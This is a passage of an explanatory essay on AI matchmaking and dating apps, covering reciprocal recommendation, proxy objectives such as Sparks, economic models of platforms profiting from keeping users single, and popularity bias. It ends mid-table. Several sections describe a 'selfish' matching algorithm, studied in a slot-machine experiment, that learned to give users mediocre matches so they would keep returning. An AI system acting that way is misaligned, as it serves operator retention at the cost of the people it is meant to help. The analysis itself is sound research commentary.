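# Whose Interests Should AI Matchmakers Serve? Alignment Problems in Brokering Friendship and Romance

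## What does an AI matchmaker do, and whom does it affect?

An AI matchmaker is any AI system that selects or arranges introductions between people, whether for romance or for friendship. Many people use one without thinking of it that way. On Tinder, users swipe right on profiles they like, and an algorithm decides which profiles they see and in what order. Newer services interview their users by voice and then propose a single person. Software now makes introductions that used to come mostly through friends, relatives and chance. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating Your Friends*, estimated from a national survey that 39% of the heterosexual couples in the United States who met in 2017 had met online, up from 22% in 2009. Meeting through friends, long the most common route, had dropped to about 20%. These figures predate chatbots that could usefully discuss a person's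 past relationships.

### One introduction, from interview to meeting

Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, had grown tired of ordinary dating apps and tried Known, a local startup. She talked for about 15 minutes to an AI voice that asked about her upbringing, education, what she had learned from past relationships and whether she wanted something serious (South China Morning Post, *No more swiping?*, 2026). By October, *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) put the interview at 30 minutes. Weeks after Lansley's interview, Known proposed a stranger and explained in writing why the two could be compatible. Lansley did not see the appeal and was reluctant to spend the US$15 that a meeting would have cost.

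Known's proposal was an introduction, which means showing or proposing one person to another. The stranger was Lansley's counterpart, someone with their own interests who had presumably sat through the same interview. If both had said yes, they would have been a match. Apps and newspapers often use "match" for the proposal itself, which hides the possibility that one side isn't interested. After a match, Known's users pay and meet in person. The app has no profiles to browse and no chat, and the payment helps prevent no-shows, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman*. The company doesn't know how the meeting went or what followed unless somebody reports back.

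Between the interview and the proposal, Known had to pick that stranger from among all its users. A research prototype shows one way a language model might do this. *Love First, Know Later* (2025) uses written personas of two people and has an AI system play both of them on a speed date, each with private thoughts that the other cannot read. A model prompted to act as a relationship psychologist then reads the conversation and rates the pair from 0 to 10 on qualities such as shared values, signs of mutual attraction and long-term potential. To calibrate the rating, the researchers show the model ten real examples, five of pairs who matched and five of pairs who did not.

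Larger platforms more often rely on users' behaviour. They use profiles and past likes to predict how likely each of two users is to like the other.

### Why both directions matter

Recommending people to people, which researchers call reciprocal recommendation, differs from recommending films because both sides have to say yes. Suppose A would like B with probability 0.9, and B would like A with probability 0.1. If the two answers are independent, the chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If C and D would each like the other with probability 0.5, their chance is 0.25, nearly three times as high. A system that ranked people only by A's taste would put B at the top of A's list and mostly lead to disappointment.

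Multiplying two one-sided scores is only one way to combine them, and *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) lists several. Suppose A and B's scores for each other are 0.9 and 0.1, while C and D's are both 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.5 for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.3 for A and B, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes lopsided pairs more, is 0.18. Both leave C and D at 0.5. RECON, which *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes as the first dating recommender to take reciprocity into account, used the harmonic mean. A platform that picks a formula is deciding how much one person's strong interest should count when the other person has little.

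The matchmaker then ranks the candidates for each user. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, model the chance that a user likes someone as the user's preference multiplied by the chance that the user looks that far down the list. A common assumption is that users examine the first, second and third places with probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If C and D are first on each other's lists, their chance of a match is still 0.25. If each is second, it falls to 0.0625, even though their preferences have not changed.

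Only one person can be first on a list, so a platform that ranks people also rations exposure, or how often it shows each user to others. Tomita and Yokoyama explicitly treat this as dividing a scarce good. Recommenders tend to show already popular users more often than others, which is called popularity bias. This wastes places on the list even by the platform's own standards, because a popular person can only talk to so many admirers.

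### Three forms of AI matchmaker

The products on sale in 2026 differ mainly in how much choosing they leave to the user.

Tinder and Hinge rank profiles and show the user many people, one after another, and the user decides whom to reject. The apps also use AI for more than ranking profiles. Tinder has described on its engineering blog how it ranks a user's own photos, and Hinge suggests opening lines.

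Known is one of a group of services that offer curated introductions after an AI interview. Amata, in New York, proposes a pairing and plans the date once both people agree. Joey AI has no app; it begins with a phone call and connects people by text. *The Newest Dating App Doesn't Let You Swipe* (Charlie, 2026), a radio station's article, reports that Ditto does away with swiping and tells its users whom to date. In India, an AI voice on the app Wavelength pitches each candidate before the user sees a photo, according to *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (Fullerton, 2026). A curated service saves its users work but gives them much less information for judging its suggestions. Someone who swipes past forty poor suggestions on Tinder can tell that the ranking is poor, whereas Lansley saw one person and could not know who else Known had considered.

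A delegated agent writes, negotiates or chooses on one person's behalf. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from assistance, where software polishes a message but the user remains its author. A delegated agent may start a conversation, keep it going and screen the other person while its user sleeps. The agent doesn't have to come from a dating company. *A Reddit user gave an AI agent 6 months and $50,000* (Caswell, 2026) describes a man who asked Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, to find him a wife.

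Some dating apps already do part of a matchmaker's job. Tinder, which was built for swiping, offers a daily set of curated matches through its Chemistry feature, according to Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Status update summary*. Grindr, an app for gay men, has launched a premium tier called Edge that evaluates compatibility and recommends dates. Grindr's chief executive compared Edge to a concierge in Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026).

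### The industry in late 2026

Much of this experimenting comes from companies in trouble. Marketplace reports that the global dating app market's revenue fell in 2025 for the first time. Match Group, the largest company, owns Tinder and Hinge. Tinder had 7% fewer monthly users in March 2026 than a year before, which Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) presented as progress because it was the slowest decline in 31 months. Hinge was growing, with 15% more paying users. For the group as a whole, FinancialContent's *Match Group's (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reports 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter, down 5% from a year earlier, while revenue per paying user rose 3%.

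Bumble has fared worse. Its paying users fell 16.4% to 3.2 million in the second quarter, and in October it agreed to be bought by the investment firm Ithaca Holdings for $1.3 billion, as KSL's *Bumble to go private in $1.3 billion deal* reported. Investors had valued it at $14 billion in 2021.

Justin McLeod, the founder of Hinge, left the company at the end of 2025 to start Overtone, a voice-based AI matchmaking service. In *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*, Fullerton (2026) quotes McLeod's promise to "eliminate" dating-app profiles and the juggling of many chats, and notes that there were few solid details. Overtone had raised $18 million, some of it from Match Group, and planned to launch in a few places before the end of 2026.

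The interview services get a lot of press for their size. Amata's spokesperson told Axios that it coordinates about 2,000 first dates a month, while Tinder had 8.6 million paying users in the first quarter, in addition to its free users. For now, most people who meet strangers through an algorithm probably find them on a ranked list.

### Who has a stake in an introduction

An AI matchmaker affects both the user and the counterpart, the person the user might meet, whom product descriptions tend to leave out. Every counterpart is also a user, with a list or a matchmaker of their own, but the two may want different things from an introduction. Suppose A would be delighted to meet B, but B would say yes only one time in ten. B might prefer not to be asked.

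An AI matchmaker also affects the people it doesn't introduce. If a system places someone low on every list, almost no one sees their profile or gets the chance to reject them. That person may conclude that they are unattractive, and nothing in the app will show them how rarely they were seen.

An AI matchmaker also affects whoever runs it, which is usually a company with investors, though some governments run them too. Singapore's FirstDate matches government workers by algorithm, according to *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (Fullerton, 2026), and Tokyo's city government runs a dating app that has led to 285 marriages, according to Fullerton's August column. A company wants subscriptions, while a government may want marriages or births, and neither goal is quite the same as the user's.

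Friends and family are the last affected party, and they have mostly lost their role in matchmaking. Known's chief executive, Celeste Amadon, told Axios that the service should feel like an introduction by a friend who "understands you really, really well" and happens to know everyone in the city. A friend, however, usually knows both people and has to face them afterwards, which gives the friend a reason to care how the match goes for each. Hinge has tried to bring friends back in a smaller role. Since July, its Friend's Take feature has let them contribute notes, photos or recordings to a user's profile, and the user picks up to three. Friends can vouch for the user this way, but they have no say in whom the user meets.

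### Revenue, wishes and wellbeing

An introduction can aim at the operator's revenue, the user's wishes (what they say they want or show by their choices), or the user's wellbeing (how well their life goes as a result). These aims are easy to confuse, and in a good case they all favor the same stranger. But Known earned nothing when Lansley refused her date, and would have earned the same fee from a bad date as from a good one. Her wishes were clear, since the stranger was not her type. Nobody knows whether she would have been happier if she had gone, so a matchmaker's prediction either way would be a bold claim. An introduction can also aim at the other person's wishes and wellbeing.

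Engineers cannot program a machine to pursue any of these directly. They have to give it an objective, a countable quantity for the algorithm to maximise. Tinder's recommendation systems, for example, used to balance likes, retention and revenue, according to DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations*. In July 2026 the company began to replace them with a single system that optimises only for "Sparks", its name for conversations that go back and forth at least six times. Match Group described such conversations as a "strong proxy" on its *MTCH Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants.

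Matchmakers have to use proxies because no one can observe, when a match is made, whether two people will be glad to know each other in three years. Six exchanges also seem closer than a like to what most users want. But maximising a proxy can still lead to worse matches. Suppose Tinder can show a user one of two people (the numbers are invented). The first offers a 40% chance of a Spark and a 2% chance of a relationship that both would be happy in, and the second offers 20% and 6%. An algorithm correctly built to maximise Sparks will show the first person, even though the second is more likely to lead to a happy relationship.

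A wrong objective is an alignment problem, as AI researchers use the term, because the system competently pursues something other than what the people it should serve want. More capable AI does not help by itself, since a better predictor of chattiness would pick the first person more reliably. McLeod made the same complaint about social media when he was still running Hinge. He told Nolan (2025), in *Hinge's CEO says dating isn't something people should leave up to AI*, that social media's "optimization function was engagement and retention and not belonging and connection". He expected AI to be a "supercharged version" of it.

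Calling an objective wrong presupposes someone for whom it is wrong. That someone is usually called the principal, the person or body an agent is supposed to act for. A man who sends Claude to look for a wife is its principal, or at least believes he is. Known's principal is harder to identify, because it interviews Lansley as though it worked for her, interviews her counterpart in the same way, and has investors who expect a return from both. Tinder's Sparks have a similar double role. Match Group presents them as a signal of real connection between users, and tells its shareholders that more Sparks should raise retention. It defines retention as the share of existing users who remain active after 30 days, so a couple who meet on Tinder and delete the app count against it.

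## Does a matchmaker profit from keeping people single?

Many people suspect that dating companies would rather keep their users single. The argument behind the suspicion goes roughly like this:

1. The company earns money for as long as people are searching.
2. A good match ends the search, and for two customers at once.
3. The company influences how good the matches are.
4. Therefore, the company gains from making matches worse.

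A hypothetical example shows why a matchmaker might profit from keeping people single. A subscriber pays $30 a month and has a 10% chance each month of finding a lasting partner, so on average she will search for ten months and pay $300. If a better algorithm doubles her chances, she will leave after five months on average, and the company will earn only $150 from her.

ofer, a commenter on an online forum, stated the argument for companies that choose matches by machine learning. A match after which both users leave for good looks terrible on the measures the company probably optimises, so the company has a reason to train its models to avoid such matches. No manager would have to ask for this. A system trained to maximise retention could pick it up from the data, provided it could tell which couples were likely to last.

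Still, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. The subscriber might pay $60 a month for the better algorithm, or recommend it to her friends. If the matches are bad enough, she might give up on the app. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of how much these things matter. The models give opposite answers, mostly because their assumptions differ about prices and what people do after a match.

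### The cost of a selfish algorithm

Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, start from what happens after an introduction. The user receives utility u, from 0 for a useless match to 1 for a perfect one, and leaves the site. In each later period, the user returns with probability q(u). Abeliuk and colleagues assume that q is zero at both ends, because a user who got nothing gives up on the site and a user with a perfect partner has no reason to return. In between, q rises and then falls. A simple example is q(u) = u(1 − u), which peaks at u = 0.5, so users return most often after a mediocre match.

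The model compares a "fair" algorithm, which pairs people to maximise the sum of their utilities, with a "selfish" one, which maximises the number of people on the site in the long run. A user who returns with probability q spends a share q/(1 + q) of the time on the site, so the selfish algorithm chooses the pairing that maximises the sum of these shares.

In a market of two men and two women, suppose the first man and the first woman have a compatibility of 0.95, as do the second man and the second woman, but either cross-pairing has only 0.5. The fair algorithm makes the two good pairs, for a total utility of 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9 (the model counts one side of the market). In a good pair q is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, so each man would spend less than 5% of his time on the site. In a cross-pair q is 0.25, and he would spend 20% of his time there. The selfish algorithm therefore makes the cross-pairs,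 for a total utility of 1.0. Compared with the fair algorithm, it almost halves the users' utility and more than quadruples their use of the site.

Game theorists measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which here is the selfish total divided by the fair total in the worst case that any set of compatibilities could produce. In the example, the ratio is 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that with q(u) = u(1 − u) it never falls below 0.1815, no matter how many users there are. They took this as good news because a site can grow without making the worst case any worse. But the guarantee is weak, because it allows losses of up to 82% of what a fair algorithm would have given users. The true worst case may be milder than the proven limit.

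The result depends heavily on the shape of q. The low end of the curve has some support. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports that users with few matches on one large dating platform were much more likely to leave within a month, so a company that gives its users too few matches also hurts itself. The high end depends on what people are looking for. ofer restricted the argument to users who want a monogamous, long-term relationship, and for them a return rate near zero after a perfect match seems right. Someone who enjoys dating itself might come back more often after a good experience. Abeliuk and colleagues allow for this with a family of curves, q(u) = u(1 − u)^(1−α), whose peak moves toward u = 1 as α rises. With α = 0.9, users in the good pairs above would return with probability 0.70 and users in the cross-pairs with probability 0.47, so even the selfish algorithm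 would choose the good pairs over the cross-pairs.

### Slot machines in place of partners

Since nobody knows the real curve, Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the selfish algorithm had to learn it from people's behavior. Six people played at a time, three under each algorithm, sharing 13 slot machines. Each player started with an assigned machine, which paid random amounts around an average unknown to the player. In each of ten rounds, the player could keep the machine, ask for a different one, or quit and collect 6 cents for every round left. Keeping a machine stood for staying in a relationship, and asking for another stood for going back to the dating site. Only one player could use a machine at a time, and some machines paid better for everybody.

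The researchers ran three versions. In the first, a few machines paid very well and most paid poorly. In the second, the payoffs were symmetric. In the third, most machines paid well.

In all three versions, players earned more under the fair algorithm than they would have under random assignment. Under the selfish algorithm, they earned slightly less than under random assignment. Players earned at most twice as much under the fair algorithm as under the selfish one, and the gap shrank as good machines became more common. As intended, players under the selfish algorithm asked for a new machine at least 50% more often, but they were not significantly more likely to quit.

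The selfish algorithm could do worse than chance for players because it had every player's average payoff from every machine. It used this information to find machines that were good enough to keep people playing but bad enough to make them want another. In the version with few good machines, its players earned on average exactly the 6 cents they would have collected by not playing at all. The algorithm was not given this figure, but it learned from the players' clicks roughly how little it had to give them to keep them playing.

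The game leaves out much of dating. A slot machine can't reject a player and has no interests of its own, so nothing in the game corresponds to the other person in a match. The algorithm was also better informed than any dating company, since no company knows how happy each of its users would be with every other. Players saw their winnings in cents after every round, whereas people may take years to find out whether they chose well, and no player could warn the next group about the algorithm. Because the experimenters chose the selfish objective themselves, the experiment is good evidence of what such an objective does when a well-informed algorithm pursues it, but it doesn't show whether any company has adopted one.

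### How better data can make matches worse

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) shows how a company can match people worse as it learns more about them. In its model, a monopoly platform knows how desirable each user is, and everyone agrees on the ranking. Users pay for each round of searching, in which they receive one introduction and can accept it or keep looking.

Suppose sought-after users have a value of 2 and ordinary users a value of 1, and each partner's benefit from a relationship is the product of the two values. Two sought-after users get 4 each, a mixed couple get 2 each, and two ordinary users get 1 each. Total benefit is highest when users pair with others of the same value, which economists call positive assortative matching. Suppose also that three ordinary users join for every sought-after one, and that no one leaves for unrelated reasons. These numbers are invented, but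 the following payments are calculated with Gieselmann's formulas.

| What the company does | Sought-after user pays | Each ordinary user pays | Total from one sought-after and three ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges each group its own fee and introduces the right partner at once | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Charges everyone a fee of 1 and introduces the right partner at once | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Charges everyone 0.5 a round and mixes in unsuitable partners | 2 | 1 | 5 |

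In the last case, the company lets sought-after users meet each other only one time in four, so they search for four rounds on average. Ordinary users meet each other half the time and search for two rounds. The company uses its data to lengthen the search. If it knew nothing about its users and paired them at random for the same fee, sought-after users would meet each other about 37% of the time and search for fewer than three rounds on average.

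A matchmaker profits from keeping people single only because it has to charge everyone the same price. A company that can charge each group as much as it likes makes the most money by introducing the right partner immediately. Gieselmann proves this in general and, conversely, that perfect matching stops being the most profitable policy once a price ceiling is low enough. Real companies face price ceilings. Apple's app store caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, less than a tenth of what traditional matchmakers charge. Many users are also reluctant to pay a large sum online.

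Perfect matching can still be a bad deal for users. In the first row, users find the right partner at once but hand over the entire value of the relationship. Sought-after users therefore keep nothing, compared with 2 under the deliberate mismatching and 3 in the second row.

Gieselmann gives two further reasons for a company to prefer long searches. First, if doubling the ads in a session brings in less than twice the money, the company earns more by showing fewer ads over more sessions. Second, some users are overconfident. An ordinary user who believes they are sought-after will turn down other ordinary users, while sought-after users turn them down, so they keep searching and paying until they leave for some other reason. With the numbers above and a 5% chance per round of leaving anyway, the company gains from exploiting such people once they make up about 2% of ordinary users. It can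 gain this way even if it can set whatever prices it likes.

This model makes the strong assumption that everyone agrees on who is desirable. If tastes differed completely, there would be no sought-after group to ration. A company could still profit from a slow search, as the next model shows, but in a different way.

### Neglecting compatibility

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models people's tastes as points on a circle. The closer two people are on the circle, the better they suit each other, and nobody is more desirable overall than anybody else. A monopoly platform filters out partners who are too far away and introduces the rest at random. Couples then leave the platform and gradually find out how well they suit each other. If the fit is poor, they split up and can pay a fee to search again. New users join for free, so the platform earns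 only from people whose relationships have failed.

If γ is the share of matches that last, a user has on average 1/γ − 1 failed matches before a lasting one. With a return fee of $20, the company earns 3 × $20 = $60 per user if a quarter of matches last, and $20 if half do.

Antler and colleagues ask whether such a company would pay for faster introductions or for better predictions of who suits whom. Faster introductions make it less painful to give up a so-so partner, so people become pickier, more couples split up and more people return to the service. Better predictions also make returning more attractive, but fewer people return overall because couples are better suited from the start and more of them stay together. Faster introductions therefore increase the company's profit and better predictions reduce it, even after the company adjusts its fee, although users benefit from both.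 The result also holds if the company charges a monthly fee or earns a little from advertising.

This story is less sinister than Gieselmann's. The company only has to put its engineers to work on something else, not identify anyone's ideal partner and hide them.

An interview like Known's is an investment in the kind of information that this monopolist would neglect. Start-ups have few returning customers to lose, which may be partly why they took up such interviews, although they have plenty of other reasons to try new things. Tinder and Grindr have also launched features for compatibility or curated matches, which the model would not predict from a monopolist. But neither is quite a monopolist, and we can't tell from a feature's name how much the company has spent on making it accurate.

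### A platform that never mismatches

*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2026) most directly challenges the suspicion that matchmakers profit from keeping people single. Its platform is also a revenue-maximising monopoly that serves a more and a less productive type of user, but it never introduces people of different types. This holds even if users pay only while they are unmatched, which should give the platform the strongest incentive to keep them waiting.

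In this model the company doesn't know who belongs to which type. It offers two memberships, each with its own price and pool of people, and users choose between them. If it put some sought-after people into the cheap pool, sought-after users would find the cheap membership more tempting, since they gain the most from meeting each other. The company would then have to lower the price of the expensive membership to keep them there. It would also lose money because mixing the pools would reduce the total value of the matches, and with it what users are willing to pay.

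Gieselmann and Wittbrodt disagree less than their titles suggest, because in both models a company that can charge for quality provides it. Wittbrodt's platform can always set two prices, and it matches perfectly. Gieselmann's also matches perfectly if it can charge each type of user a separate, high enough fee.

Wittbrodt also drops part of the second premise. Couples in the model break up at a fixed rate, however well suited they are, so the company loses no more repeat business from a good match than from a bad one. In Antler and colleagues' model, the company is reluctant to make good matches only because well-suited couples stay together.

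The result also depends on Wittbrodt's no-holdout condition, which requires that an ordinary user never find it worthwhile to reject another ordinary user in the hope of meeting someone sought-after. This is harder to satisfy when meetings are frequent and people are patient. For very patient users who would spend half their time single, Wittbrodt's formula requires a match between two ordinary people to produce more than two-thirds of what a mixed match produces. If they would spend less than a third of their time single, no values satisfy the condition. Dating apps make meetings frequent, and Gieselmann cites evidence from American cities that most users write to people more desirable than themselves. These users may not reject everyone else, but their behavior makes the condition look doubtful for dating. Wittbrodt shows by example that a matchmaker can profit from mismatching users when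 the condition fails.

Even when the condition holds, some users of this platform may wait longer than necessary. If the company can control how often people meet, it may arrange meetings less often for those on the cheap membership so that sought-after users don't choose it. It may also exclude ordinary users if serving them would require too large a cut in the price of the expensive membership.

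### What the company charges for

If pricing causes much of the problem, a different pricing scheme might solve it. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares a subscription, which users pay for as long as they search, with a contract, under which they pay once and the company searches until they find a partner or the candidates run out. When the company can choose among candidates of different quality, the most profitable policy under a subscription is to show users the worst possible matches. Under a contract, the most profitable policy is to match them as quickly as possible, because each extra month of searching adds costs but no revenue.

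Contracts are also more profitable than subscriptions when operating costs are low, as they usually are online. If matching is slow enough, they lead to more matches as well. Cui and Hamilton argue that most dating apps still sell subscriptions because a subscription always earns at least 36.7% of what a contract would and is much easier to run, since neither side has to commit to anything.

The weakness of contracts is that either side may not keep its promises. A company paid in full in advance has little reason to work hard afterwards, because finding a partner sooner saves it only the cost of running the search, which is small for software. If the user pays only on success, the company has to find out about the match and collect the money from someone who no longer needs its service. Cui and Hamilton's model assumes that both sides keep their promises.

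A fee for each date falls somewhere in between. It gives the company no reason to make people wait, but a reason to prefer ten disappointing dates to two good ones.

### Does competition help?

In an ordinary market, a firm that deliberately sold a poor product would lose customers to its competitors. Abeliuk and colleagues add this possibility to their model by assuming that a user who wants to date again either returns to the same site or tries a rival, and that a better last match makes returning more likely. As users become less likely to come back from a rival, the selfish algorithm moves toward giving everyone the best possible match.

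A site has to risk losing its customers almost permanently before it treats them really well. With q(u) = u(1 − u), a site without competitors would aim to give users a utility of 0.5. If users who have left for a rival return with probability 0.1 in each period, the site's best choice rises to about 0.71. If they return with probability 0.01, it rises to 0.90.

Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, study how effective companies would choose to make their matching technology. They find that when users value the service highly, a company with more power over prices offers worse technology. Two of them explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* that this is because a monopolist who can charge a high monthly fee loses a lot when a subscriber leaves. Strong competition keeps profit margins low, so companies lose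 less from each departure and try to win customers by improving their technology.

This seems to contradict Gieselmann's model, in which freedom over prices leads to perfect matching. The difference is probably due to when the company gets paid. Gieselmann's company can collect the whole value of a relationship in a single round, so it then has no reason to keep the customer. If a company has to collect that value month by month, it loses more from each early departure when the monthly fee is higher. Wu and Padmanabhan recommend commissions, or a large up-front fee covering a longer period.

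According to Wu and colleagues, two other features of dating markets weaken the effect of competition. The first is that a matchmaker is more useful when more people are on it. Each couple that leaves makes it a little worse for the remaining users, which gives the company another reason to keep them. The second is patience. People in a hurry to settle down will pay extra for a service that works quickly, but people who are happy to wait prefer a cheap one, so competing companies have less reason to improve when users are patient.

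Competition between matchmakers can also make matches worse. In *Competing Matchmaking*, Damiano and Li (2005) consider matchmakers that use high prices to keep a market exclusive, so that the people in it meet others like themselves. When two matchmakers undercut each other, the better market becomes less exclusive, and the total value of the matches can be lower than under a monopoly, even though more people take part.

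On the other hand, rivals can offer users a real choice. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) shows how a dating site that limits its users to a few candidates can survive alongside one with unlimited profiles, and charge more, so the biggest site need not take over the whole market. People with fewer candidates are more likely to say yes to any one of them. Limited choice appeals most to people who dislike being alone, and they will pay extra to be among others who feel the same. According to the paper, customers of eHarmony, which restricted choice, paid on average 25% more than customers of Match. The people who most want a partner may therefore be able to pay for a site that serves them better.

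All of this requires users to be able to tell a good matchmaker from a bad one. Cui and Hamilton note that in Wu and colleagues' model, competition makes matchmakers serve users' interests when information about match quality is perfect. Users of real services have very little of this information. A subscriber who has met nobody after six months cannot know whether another app would have worked better for them. Competition between apps may also be weak, because Match Group owns several of the best-known ones and Gieselmann cites research suggesting that users see even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent products.

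### Reputation and word of mouth

Another commenter replied to ofer that almost everyone leaves a dating app eventually. The company can only influence how they leave, and it is far better off if they leave with a partner, because happy couples persuade others to take the app seriously.

How much this helps depends on how many customers a couple bring in. Suppose a company could delay a match between two subscribers by six months. At $30 a month each, it would earn an extra $360. The delay would lose money if the couple would have brought in $400 in new subscriptions by meeting on time, but it would make money if they would have brought in only $200.

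A third participant doubted that word of mouth still helps an app like Tinder much, since everyone has already heard of it. The defender of the companies replied that other subscription businesses measure word of mouth carefully and give it a lot of weight, but admitted having no special knowledge of dating. The doubt seems well founded for the largest apps, because an unknown start-up has much more to gain than Tinder from word of mouth about a wedding.

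An app's reputation also depends on what people can see, and they can't see the couples who would have met through a better algorithm. An app with millions of users will produce many weddings even if it matches people badly. Friends will notice those couples, while users who stay single may blame themselves. Word of mouth should hurt an app that leads to no dates or unpleasant ones, but it is much less likely to hurt one that makes a two-month search last eight months.

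The best direct evidence that some companies think this way comes from recruiting. Wu and Padmanabhan report that a senior executive complained to them that the firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could find new ones. The firm then experimented with less effective technology. This is one anecdote from another industry, and the two researchers caution in INSEAD Knowledge, "We are not claiming that matchmaking firms are deliberately providing substandard technology."

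### When the argument holds

A matchmaker most plausibly profits from keeping people single when it earns from subscriptions or advertising and cannot charge much more for better matches. This also requires users who want one lasting partner, since people who enjoy dating for its own sake may come back after a good match. They must also lack a better alternative or be unable to recognise one. Under these conditions, the company gains from a longer search unless users become discouraged enough to quit, so it would aim for mediocre matches and avoid terrible ones.

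A company can't withhold good matches on purpose unless it can identify them. If couples' futures are largely unpredictable, it has little to withhold. Better prediction would make both this sabotage and better matchmaking possible, and the company's revenue model would help determine which one users got.

Neglect requires much less. Managers only have to reward work that brings people back and fail to reward work on lasting compatibility. The company doesn't need to know who suits whom, and nobody in it needs to wish users ill. This seems the likelier way for a dating company to keep people single, and from the outside it would be hard to tell such a company from one trying its best at a difficult problem.

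Some matchmakers have less incentive to keep people single, or an incentive to pair them off. A start-up may need success stories, some matchmakers collect a large fee only when a relationship lasts, and Tokyo's city government runs its app because it wants marriages.

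## What do dating platforms optimise, and who is left out?

Any incentive a dating company has to keep people single affects its users only through the ranking it runs. Most companies do not publish what their rankings maximise. Tinder's announcement about Sparks is an exception, but outsiders still cannot check how the system behaves. The best information comes from researchers who have worked with a company's data, although companies that give academics access may not be typical.

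CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had over 1.5 million users, is unusually well documented. According to *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026), for each man and woman it estimates the probability that he will use the recommendations the next day, that he will like her, that she will log in within a week, and that she will like him back. It multiplies the four probabilities and shows each man the women with the highest results, with a few adjustments to ease crowding on the most popular profiles. Women can also send the first like, but men usually do.

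CoupLink's ranking mainly maximises expected matches. The company also tracks the share of users who get at least one match, because it believes having one makes a big difference to satisfaction and retention. These goals can conflict, since the easiest way to produce another match is often to show users someone who already has plenty of matches.

### One place on a list

Suppose Dan opens a dating app that charges him for each message, and the app can show him one profile. The table gives invented figures for four women. The last column shows how much one more match would raise each woman's chance of still using the app next month. One more match would raise Dan's chance by 0.05.

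| | Times the app has shown her | Matches so far | Chance that Dan writes | Chance that she accepts | Chance of a match | Effect of a match on her chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Bea | 50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Dee | 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.20 |

If the company wants revenue today, it should show Dan Ana's profile, because he is most likely to pay to write to her, even though she will probably ignore him. It should show him Bea's profile if it wants matches.

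To maximise retention, the platform should show him Cleo. He is slightly less likely to match with her than with Bea, but a match would do much more to keep Cleo on the app than it would to keep Bea. Counting both people in each match, the expected gain in retention is 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.025 from showing him Cleo and 0.12 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.0084 from showing him Bea.

A company that wanted to give every woman equal exposure would show Dee, who has had the least. Many fairness rules instead make exposure proportional to merit, which here means a woman's average chance of matching with the men on the platform. If Dan's tastes are typical, Cleo has had 10/0.10 = 100 showings per unit of merit and Dee has had 5/0.02 = 250. A merit-based rule would therefore also choose Cleo, because she has had less exposure relative to her merit.

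Only a platform that aims for equal exposure helps Dee. She is hard to match, so a company that measures its success by messages, matches or logins gains little by showing her to anyone.

### Popularity bias on a South Korean app

Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, measured popularity bias on a major dating app in South Korea, using 15 months of records on 198,857 men and 39,939 women. Every day the app showed each user two people and let the user rate their attractiveness from 1 to 5. For each extra point in a person's average rating, the app recommended them 64% more often, after allowing for sex, age, smoking and several other characteristics. The effect compounds, so someone with a rating of 4 would appear about 2.7 times as often as an otherwise similar person with a rating of 2. The app recommended people who had verified their names 27% more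 often than those who had not.

A recommender can favor attractive people even if nobody at the company decided that it should. It learns from the outcomes of past introductions, which exist only for the pairs an earlier version showed. It gets a lot of evidence that popular people attract likes and hardly any about people such as Dee, so it keeps showing the popular ones.

In *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025) try to break this loop by giving more weight to outcomes from pairs the system was unlikely to display. They divide each recorded outcome by the chance that the system would have displayed that pair, so an outcome counts twice if the chance was 0.5 and 100 times if it was 0.01. A few very large weights could make the results erratic, so the method also divides by the total weight and can cap individual weights.

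On synthetic data, this correction lowered the Gini coefficient of exposure from 0.708 to 0.535. (The coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same exposure and close to 1 when one person gets nearly all of it.) The rankings also became slightly more accurate. But the correction can't help with pairs the system would never show, so a platform has to make some introductions at random to learn about them.

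### Does revenue cost users matches?

The South Korean app charges users to open profiles and send messages, but not to accept messages, so it can earn money from messages that recipients don't accept. Women with above-average ratings accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, while other women accepted 13%. For men, the figures were 38.7% and 45.2%.

Çeldir trained a model to predict whose profiles each user would view, whom they would message and whose messages they would accept, and used it to simulate 15 months under three rankings. The revenue ranking chose the people a user was most likely to view and message. The match ranking also took into account whether the recipient would accept the message. The third chose people at random, for comparison.

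| Ranking | Popular women among those shown to men | Messages from men | Matches from these | Popular men among those shown to women | Messages from women | Matches from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 | 68% | 99,870 | 44,793 |
| Matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 | 66% | 97,799 | 45,443 |
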